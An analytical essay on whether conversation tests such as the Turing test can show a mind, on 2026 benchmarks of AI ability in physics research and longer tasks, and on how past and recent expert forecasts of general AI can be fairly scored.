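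### Why more conversation won't settle the question of a mind

Someone who agrees with Searle and someone who thinks the right program is enough for a mind can expect the same transcripts, so a longer test or a cleverer judge won't show which of them is right. Asking the machine about its feelings doesn't help either, because a model that has learned from people's writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any, and developers can train a model to deny having them.

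Halpern mainly objects that Turing asserted, without argument, that a machine that fools enough people must be thinking. Turing's defenders try to supply the missing argument by saying that we judge other people by their answers too. Halpern denies this. He says we accept people as thinking beings on sight, and if someone talks nonsense, we suppose they are drunk or ill.

This seems right as an account of our habits, and there is a reason for the habit. Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can go with a mind, and other people have brains of the same kind. A language model has no such brain, so its words are the only evidence we have that it has a mind. But lacking a brain doesn't prove that it lacks a mind. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, calls the dogma that only living things can be intelligent "meat chauvinism", and cites the lasting influence of the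 Chinese room as a sign of it. To make progress, researchers would need a theory of which features of brains produce minds, and they have none that most of them accept.

### What a short game rewards

General ability is easier to discuss, because a machine either can do a task or can't. But a machine might pass for a person without much general ability. The first Loebner contest, in 1991, is an example. Ten judges talked to eight terminals, six run by programs and two by people, with fourteen minutes and a set topic for each terminal. The winning program, whose topic was "Whimsical Conversation", mostly reused the judges' own words in its replies, and five judges called it human. When it repeated one judge's typing errors, he thought it was making fun of him.

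The program scored 50% despite having almost no abilities. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, and several judges thought she knew too much to be human. Halpern blamed the judges and suggested that they demand replies to the ideas in a question and penalize any repetition of its key words. Halpern expected judges who did this to improve much faster than programs. This method would have worked in 1991, but language models can easily answer a question without repeating its key words.

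Jones and Bergen's games were much better tests, but success still depended more on manner than ability. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and GPT-4.5 won only half as often without its persona prompt, though it could solve the same problems either way. A good measure of general ability wouldn't change that much because of an instruction to use slang.

The interrogators may be more to blame for this than the game. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, gave language models every part. A model B questions a hidden partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a different model, A, that is imitating B. A passes if

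Pr[B judges correctly] ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small allowance above guessing. The researchers played this game with nine models, and the scores ranked them much as standard tests of ability do. As judges, the models asked about science, mathematics and logic more often than human interrogators do. Imitation can evidently track ability if the judge makes the imitator show some.

### Able machines that would fail

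A very able machine can also fail. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove this for their own game with a simple example. Suppose every copy of B stores the same password and asks its partner for it. A doesn't have the password, so B catches it every time, however able A is. If A can talk to a copy of B beforehand, it can ask for the password and then pass perfectly, even though its ability hasn't changed.

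Turing saw that a person who can think might also fail a test of imitation. He wrote that a man pretending to be a computer would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. Turing was content to set aside the problem of a machine that thinks in its own way and fails, as long as some machine did pass. He was then claiming that any machine that passes is thinking, but not that every thinking machine would pass. That position is consistent, but it depends on the test being hard to pass without thinking, and the 1991 contest shows how easy a bad version can be.

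Pantsar has a plausible explanation of why Turing accepted this. Turing wrote partly in answer to Jefferson, who warned against attributing minds to machines. Turing worried more about the opposite mistake, refusing to recognize intelligence in a machine that has it. Hiding the machine prevents a prejudiced judge from dismissing it on sight. Pantsar thinks a test must now guard against both mistakes, and asks why a test of intelligence should reward deception at all.

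Pantsar proposes instead to introduce an AI into an existing human community, such as a group that regularly works together online. The AI passes if the members haven't identified it as a computer after enough dealings with it. Its developers should aim to make it intelligent rather than to make it pass. This would test the machine for longer and on more serious matters than a five-minute chat. But it still involves deception, since the members don't even know that a test is under way.

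Speakers at a 2025 Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper were harsher. The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* reports fairly general agreement that the test is pretty meaningless and always was. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said, "Imitation is not the essence of intelligence." The computer scientist Alan Kay said that people instinctively react to a marionette's gestures even though they know it is made of wood. Sarah Dillon, a professor of English, warned that Turing was often joking in his paper.

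Marcus is right, and Turing had largely conceded the point. Kay's remark explains why some users thought ELIZA understood them, but not why interrogators comparing a machine with a real person preferred the machine. Calling the test "meaningless" also goes too far, because it measures whether people can tell a machine from a person in conversation, and many sceptics predicted that they would always be able to.

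### Fifty calculations and 56 research projects

By late 2026 researchers could test a machine on hard problems instead of guessing at its ability from conversation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, supplied by specialists. One requires calculating the size of the disturbances that develop in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which takes a full numerical simulation. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The answers are numbers that nobody could guess, and the machines worked without hints from people.

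OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average of $2.33 each. It got 46 without the web. The experts found errors in their own solutions to several problems, which had made the model's answers look wrong at first. The one problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved that either.

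Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher adapts a known method to a new case. In real research, somebody first has to find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) are poor at choosing problems and slow to switch to an easier one when they get stuck. They admit they can't quantify this.

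*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to this. Its 56 tasks are based on 42 physicists' own research. The agent gets the kind of brief that the head of a laboratory might give at the start of a project, then has ten hours to read the literature, choose its methods, produce results and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right, and the paper must meet every requirement that the physicist considered essential to valid science.

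All five of the models that Chandra and colleagues tested also attempted these projects.

| Model | Calculations solved (Chandra and colleagues) | Research attempts passed (You and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 4% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved two thirds of the calculations but didn't complete any of the projects. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 22 models in the study, got the right numbers in 46% of attempts, but still failed about two in five of those because it fell short on some essential point of scientific practice.

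The physicists read through GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts to find out what had gone wrong. Gaps in its knowledge of physics were seldom the cause. In 48% of the failures it had reasoned carelessly, for example by checking a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. In 34% it lacked an expert's sense of what matters, such as which source of error in an experiment is the large one. (A failure could have several causes.)

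Reading 27% as a school grade would be unfair, because the original projects took the physicists more than 8,000 hours in total, or roughly 140 hours each, and no human scientist attempted them in ten hours. Finishing a quarter of them in that time is remarkable, but a supervisor would still need to know a lot of physics to find out which ones were finished.

### Longer and messier work

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

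Tests of this kind need tasks with answers that researchers can check, and much human work has no such answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complained that a computer could score all of METR's earlier tasks, that none involved dealing with anyone else, and that mistakes seldom carried a penalty. Conditions are less tidy in OpenAI's own research. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 35% at launching it and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research.

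By that measure, the horizon is about three hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that the METR chart badly misrepresents what AI can do in practice. But the two kinds of figure are hard to compare because OpenAI's researchers know their own systems well, and a job that takes one of them two hours might take a skilled outsider a day. Both measures show fast improvement.

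Physical work is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, has begun testing it by giving language models control of a simulated human-shaped robot in ten household and industrial tasks. A high score would count against Dreyfus's view that intelligent behaviour depends on having a body, though a simulation leaves out much of the difficulty of a real kitchen or factory.

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to check whether models do well only on work that resembles their training. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, has cautioned that mastering it isn't proof of general intelligence, according to MindStudio.

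### Why people who accept the same results disagree

Latent Space reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI is the usual name for strong AI in the common sense. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had dismissed AGI as a meaningless concept at the anniversary meeting a year earlier, and their disagreement doesn't depend on any of the scores.

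The answer depends partly on which people the machine has to match, because "human-level" could refer to more than one comparison. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, so GPT-6 Astra already has superhuman breadth compared with one physicist. But it falls short of a researcher who has to see a whole project through, since it passed only 23% of its attempts at projects that physicists had carried out themselves.

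People also combine uneven results in different ways. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI has no scale with equal steps of improvement, like the equal steps of degrees Celsius. Averaging GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the calculations and 23% on the projects gives about 60%, but that number is meaningless because You and colleagues could have raised it by choosing easier projects. Without a common scale, some people judge a machine by what it does best. Others hold that a general intelligence can't have serious gaps, so one bad failure rules it out.

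More training may reduce the models' careless checking and poor taste in problems, as it reduced the errors on Winograd's sentences. Or these failures may be signs that the models lack something central to intelligence. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which supports the optimists but can't show where the improvement will stop. If pass rates on whole research projects climb as high as the scores on calculations without a fundamentally new kind of system, it will be hard to maintain that something central was missing.

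The term AGI seems to have several meanings, which is a smaller problem than having none. If it means beating most people at most written problems with a checkable answer, AGI had arrived by late 2026. The low pass rates on complete projects are strong evidence that it hadn't arrived if the term means being able to do the whole job of any professional, including a research physicist.

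## How common was the century view, and how can it be scored early?

Whether AI researchers thought general ability was a century away depended on the wording of the question. In 2016, one group of researchers expected machines to beat people at every task in about 45 years, while a similar group expected machines to be able to do every job in about 122 years. Respondents to two earlier polls couldn't specify a forecast of a century, because the longest option was "more than 50 years". None of these polls covered holding a conversation.

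### The polls of 1972 and 2006

The oldest known poll, from 1972, recorded how long 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to artificial intelligence thought it would take to build a system with adult human intelligence. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, showed their answers only in a graph, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found the percentages in another paper from 1973. Of those who answered, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

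The first group's prediction had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022, so about three in five of these experts were too optimistic. The other 42% were right, but "more than 50 years" could mean 51 years or 500, so nobody knows how many of them expected a century. Nobody asked how confident they were, either. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear who ran the poll.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, uses these answers to challenge the belief that early AI researchers were all absurdly optimistic. The median answer was fifty years, compared with thirty to forty in most later surveys. The form seems to have offered only about five options, so someone who thought 35 years may have had to choose 50, but even allowing for this, these experts were no more optimistic than those surveyed later.

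The strongest support for the long view came from an informal 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference held fifty years after the Dartmouth meeting that launched the field. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

The AI@50 survey is weak evidence of what experts believed. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, the number of respondents is unknown and the original record is no longer online. Many respondents were probably students, since AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* counts several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students among the attendees. Some respondents may also have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

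A small survey from the year before came closer to a century. In AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, 26 contributors to a series of technology reports gave a median date of 2085, then 80 years away, for having the knowledge and computing power to build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain.

Later surveys mostly asked by what year human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists results from surveys between 2009 and 2014, and the dates for a 50% chance all fall between 2030 and 2050. Many of the people surveyed worked on general AI or thought about it a lot, which probably made them more hopeful than other researchers.

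Even these surveys can yield a forecast of more than a century if a reporter uses the mean instead of the median. In the poll of 170 people published by PT-AI, the median year for a 90% chance of human-level AI was 2075, but a few very distant answers pulled the mean to 2183. The mean also leaves out the 16.5% who answered that the chance would never reach 90%. Only 4% said it would never reach 50%.

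### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

Sceptics such as Kassan often pointed to the failed promises of AI's founders. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do".

Simon's 1960 prediction about what machines would be able to do was as bold as it sounds, and it had failed by 1980. Muehlhauser, who tracked down many of the original texts, thinks the prediction is less sweeping in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face services. But comparative advantage is about which jobs are more economical to leave to people, and people can have one even if machines are able to do every job.

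Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed a more famous prediction to him, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article is unreliable in other ways, since it calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot that could barely manage straight corridors was fit to explore the moon. The 1967 prediction is the better example of a failure because Minsky wrote it himself.

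The mathematician I. J. Good kept changing his predicted date for advanced machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he expected an explosive advance in machine intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for a machine far beyond any human intellect to 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he gave in 1962.

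Good's first forecast applied only if someone built such a machine within the next 100 years. He called that "odds on", meaning more likely than not, so even this famous optimist may have thought there was a substantial chance that it would take more than a century.

These failures don't show what most early researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that most early papers gave no date, and sceptics may have had less reason to publish one. When Minsky bet in a 1961 discussion that existing computers would eventually read handwriting faster than people, the engineer John Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

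The best-known collection of public forecasts has the same weakness. Contractors gathered it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser sorted its 65 individual forecasts and found that 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012. Only 3 dated from 1971 to 1992. The collection therefore can't show that experts have always said "twenty years".

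Some early sceptics made criticisms that held up well. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a colleague reviewed famous AI predictions in 2014, and Muehlhauser counts them among the writers who found Dreyfus's early criticisms largely correct. Muehlhauser agreed after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report himself. But Dreyfus was right about the methods of the 1960s, and his criticisms didn't show how long it would take to find better ones.

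### How a question about jobs added 77 years

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) answered.

Grace and colleagues asked most of these researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three estimates, such as the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached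 50%.

They asked almost the same questions in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of all three surveys. The 2023 survey was by far the largest, with 2,778 respondents.

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Years away | Every job, 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
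| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The two sets of dates are hard to reconcile. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job too. Full automation should then be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers put it at least 69 years later in every survey. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same population, and the gap is too large and consistent to be due to chance differences between them.

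Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Some people may also have thought about when employers would replace their workers, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

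The questions about particular jobs seem to me the most likely cause, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. Expecting a disaster could add some years, but I doubt it would add seventy.

The averages also don't show how many researchers gave a century as their own answer. In 2016, the median answer for automating every job was a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 years and a 90% chance within 200 years. So at least half of the researchers who got this question thought an even chance was a century or more away. This is the clearest majority for the century view among AI researchers in any of these surveys, but fewer than 100 people got the question, and some may have chosen 100 years because it is a round number.

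Respondents expected their own job to take especially long to automate. Those who had studied in North America expected AI research to be automated in 124 years, and those who had studied in Asia expected it in 109 years. But the group that had studied in Asia expected every job to be automated in 104 years, which would have to include AI research.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, half of the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given number of years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, the forecast for such machines was 30 years among those educated in Asia and 74 among those educated in North America.

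A poll with an open-ended option has all of these problems and, as in 1972, also groups very different forecasts together. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a poll of fellows of the main American AI association, in which 67% expected superintelligence in more than 25 years. That answer covers both a forecast of 30 years and a forecast of 300.

The change over time is easier to trust because the wording stayed nearly the same. The predicted date for AI being able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the same date of 2060 from researchers newly surveyed in 2019. The predicted date then moved 13 years earlier in one year, shortly after ChatGPT appeared.

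### Brooks's list and the forecasts of 2026

Surveys combine the opinions of people who may have thought about the question for only a minute. Brooks took more care, publishing a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promising to check it in public. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) argued that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after it is first shown to work.

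One entry on the list compares machines with a six-year-old child. The comparison is hard to score unless someone specifies which of the child's abilities count.

Brooks has reviewed the list every January. The latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he failed to foresee, along with new predictions about language models, humanoid robots and other technologies. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the original tables, which were meant to run for decades but had become awkward to use after eight and a half years. Few dates were left to check, and many technologies had developed in directions that nobody expected in 2018.

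Brooks still maintains that it takes decades, essentially a human lifetime, to deploy a technology widely enough to reshape the world's economy. He could be right even if machines match people at every task within a few years, because he is forecasting deployment rather than ability.

Most recent forecasts put AI with general ability much less than a century away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, said 2047.

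The assumption makes these dates sound earlier than they are. The superforecasters' median probability that such AI would come at all was 80%, so their overall chance for 2047 was about 40% (half of 80%). They gave a 20% chance that it wouldn't come before 2100, and the experts' figure was similar. In 2026, therefore, many careful forecasters still considered a wait of most of a century a serious possibility, though less likely than not.

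Individual forecasters mostly gave earlier dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also from November, Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

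Many others also moved their dates earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks people who publish their dates for general AI, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. Only one person had done so in 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports slightly earlier dates from a group that models AI progress. People who publish forecasts about general AI are unusually interested in it, so their opinions may not be typical. Their dates can also move later again, as they did in 2025.

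### What an early event proves

A century forecast, such as Brooks's answer of well over 100 years, can fail early but can't succeed until it comes due, so a simple count of successes and failures is useless. In 2026, every settled century forecast about AI is a failure, because those that may still come true aren't due yet. For a long time, the same count would have made short forecasts look worse. By 1990, most of the founders' short-range predictions had come due and failed, while nobody could yet check their critics' century forecasts.

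A fairer method is to compare the probability each forecaster gave the event with what happened. Suppose a sceptic gives a machine a 10% chance of reaching some ability within 100 years, and an optimist gives it a 50% chance within 50 years. To compare their forecasts after 20 years, we need to know how each would spread their probability over time. The simplest assumption is that the chance is the same every year.

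If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance that nothing happens in *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. For the sceptic, (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.9. Twenty years is a fifth of a century, so the chance of the event in the first 20 years is

1 − 0.9^(20/100) = 0.021, or about 2%

For the optimist, (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.5, and the chance in the first 20 years is

1 − 0.5^(20/50) = 0.242, or about 24%

The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecaster over the other.

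| Outcome | Chance according to the sceptic | Chance according to the optimist | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens within 20 years | 2.1% | 24.2% | Optimist, 11.6 to 1 |
| It doesn't happen within 20 years | 97.9% | 75.8% | Sceptic, 1.3 to 1 |
| It doesn't happen within 100 years | 90% | 25% | Sceptic, 3.6 to 1 |

An event within 20 years therefore favours the optimist by nearly 12 to 1, while 20 years without one barely favour the sceptic. In this model, it would take about 190 years without the event to favour the sceptic as strongly as an early event favours the optimist.

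The right conclusion also depends on how plausible the two forecasters were to begin with. A reader who thought them equally credible should become about 92% confident in the optimist after an early event. But someone with good reason to trust the sceptic 20 times as much should still favour the sceptic, by 1.7 to 1.

The sceptic in this example isn't refuted, because things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. If a sceptic made fifty such forecasts about unrelated technologies, about one of them should come true within 20 years, and five would be very surprising. But a single event is enough to refute someone who said "never" and meant that the chance was zero.

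### Where the model breaks down

The chance probably isn't the same every year. A sceptic may think that nothing important can happen until scientists understand the brain, decades from now, and that the chance rises after that. Suppose each forecaster's yearly chance grows in proportion to the time passed, while the totals stay at 10% in 100 years for the sceptic and 50% in 50 years for the optimist. Their chances for the first 20 years then fall to 0.4% and 10.5%. An event in that period would favour the optimist by about 25 to 1, while 20 years without one would favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1.

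The 2016 survey suggests that individual researchers expected the yearly chance of automating every job to rise over time. Their median answers were 10% in 50 years and 50% in 100, whereas a constant yearly chance that gives 10% in 50 years gives only 19% in 100. The combined forecast was 10% in 20 years and 50% in 122, which fits a constant chance well, since one that gives 10% in 20 years gives 47% in 122. It hid the rise because it averaged people who had very different dates in mind.

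The calculation also requires an event that both forecasters would recognize. Such an event can be hard to find, as the dispute over whether general AI had arrived by late 2026 shows.

Related forecasts don't fail independently. If a hundred people predicted a century for the same reason and one discovery refutes it, they have made one shared mistake, so it would be wrong to multiply 12 by itself a hundred times.

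The model also doesn't use anything that happens before the event. Forecasters who also make short-range predictions provide much more evidence. In 2023 AI researchers gave a machine an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics without human help by about 2050. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had found the core of its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis with no human input. But researchers have also been too optimistic. In 2016 they gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee in less than six years, and in 2023 a similar group still expected this to happen within the next ten years.

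Short-range forecasts can be checked early, although a good record on them doesn't guarantee a good long-range one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so this evidence gives no reason to trust either group more about the distant future.

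The institute's 2026 panel made similar predictions that can be checked, about when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037.
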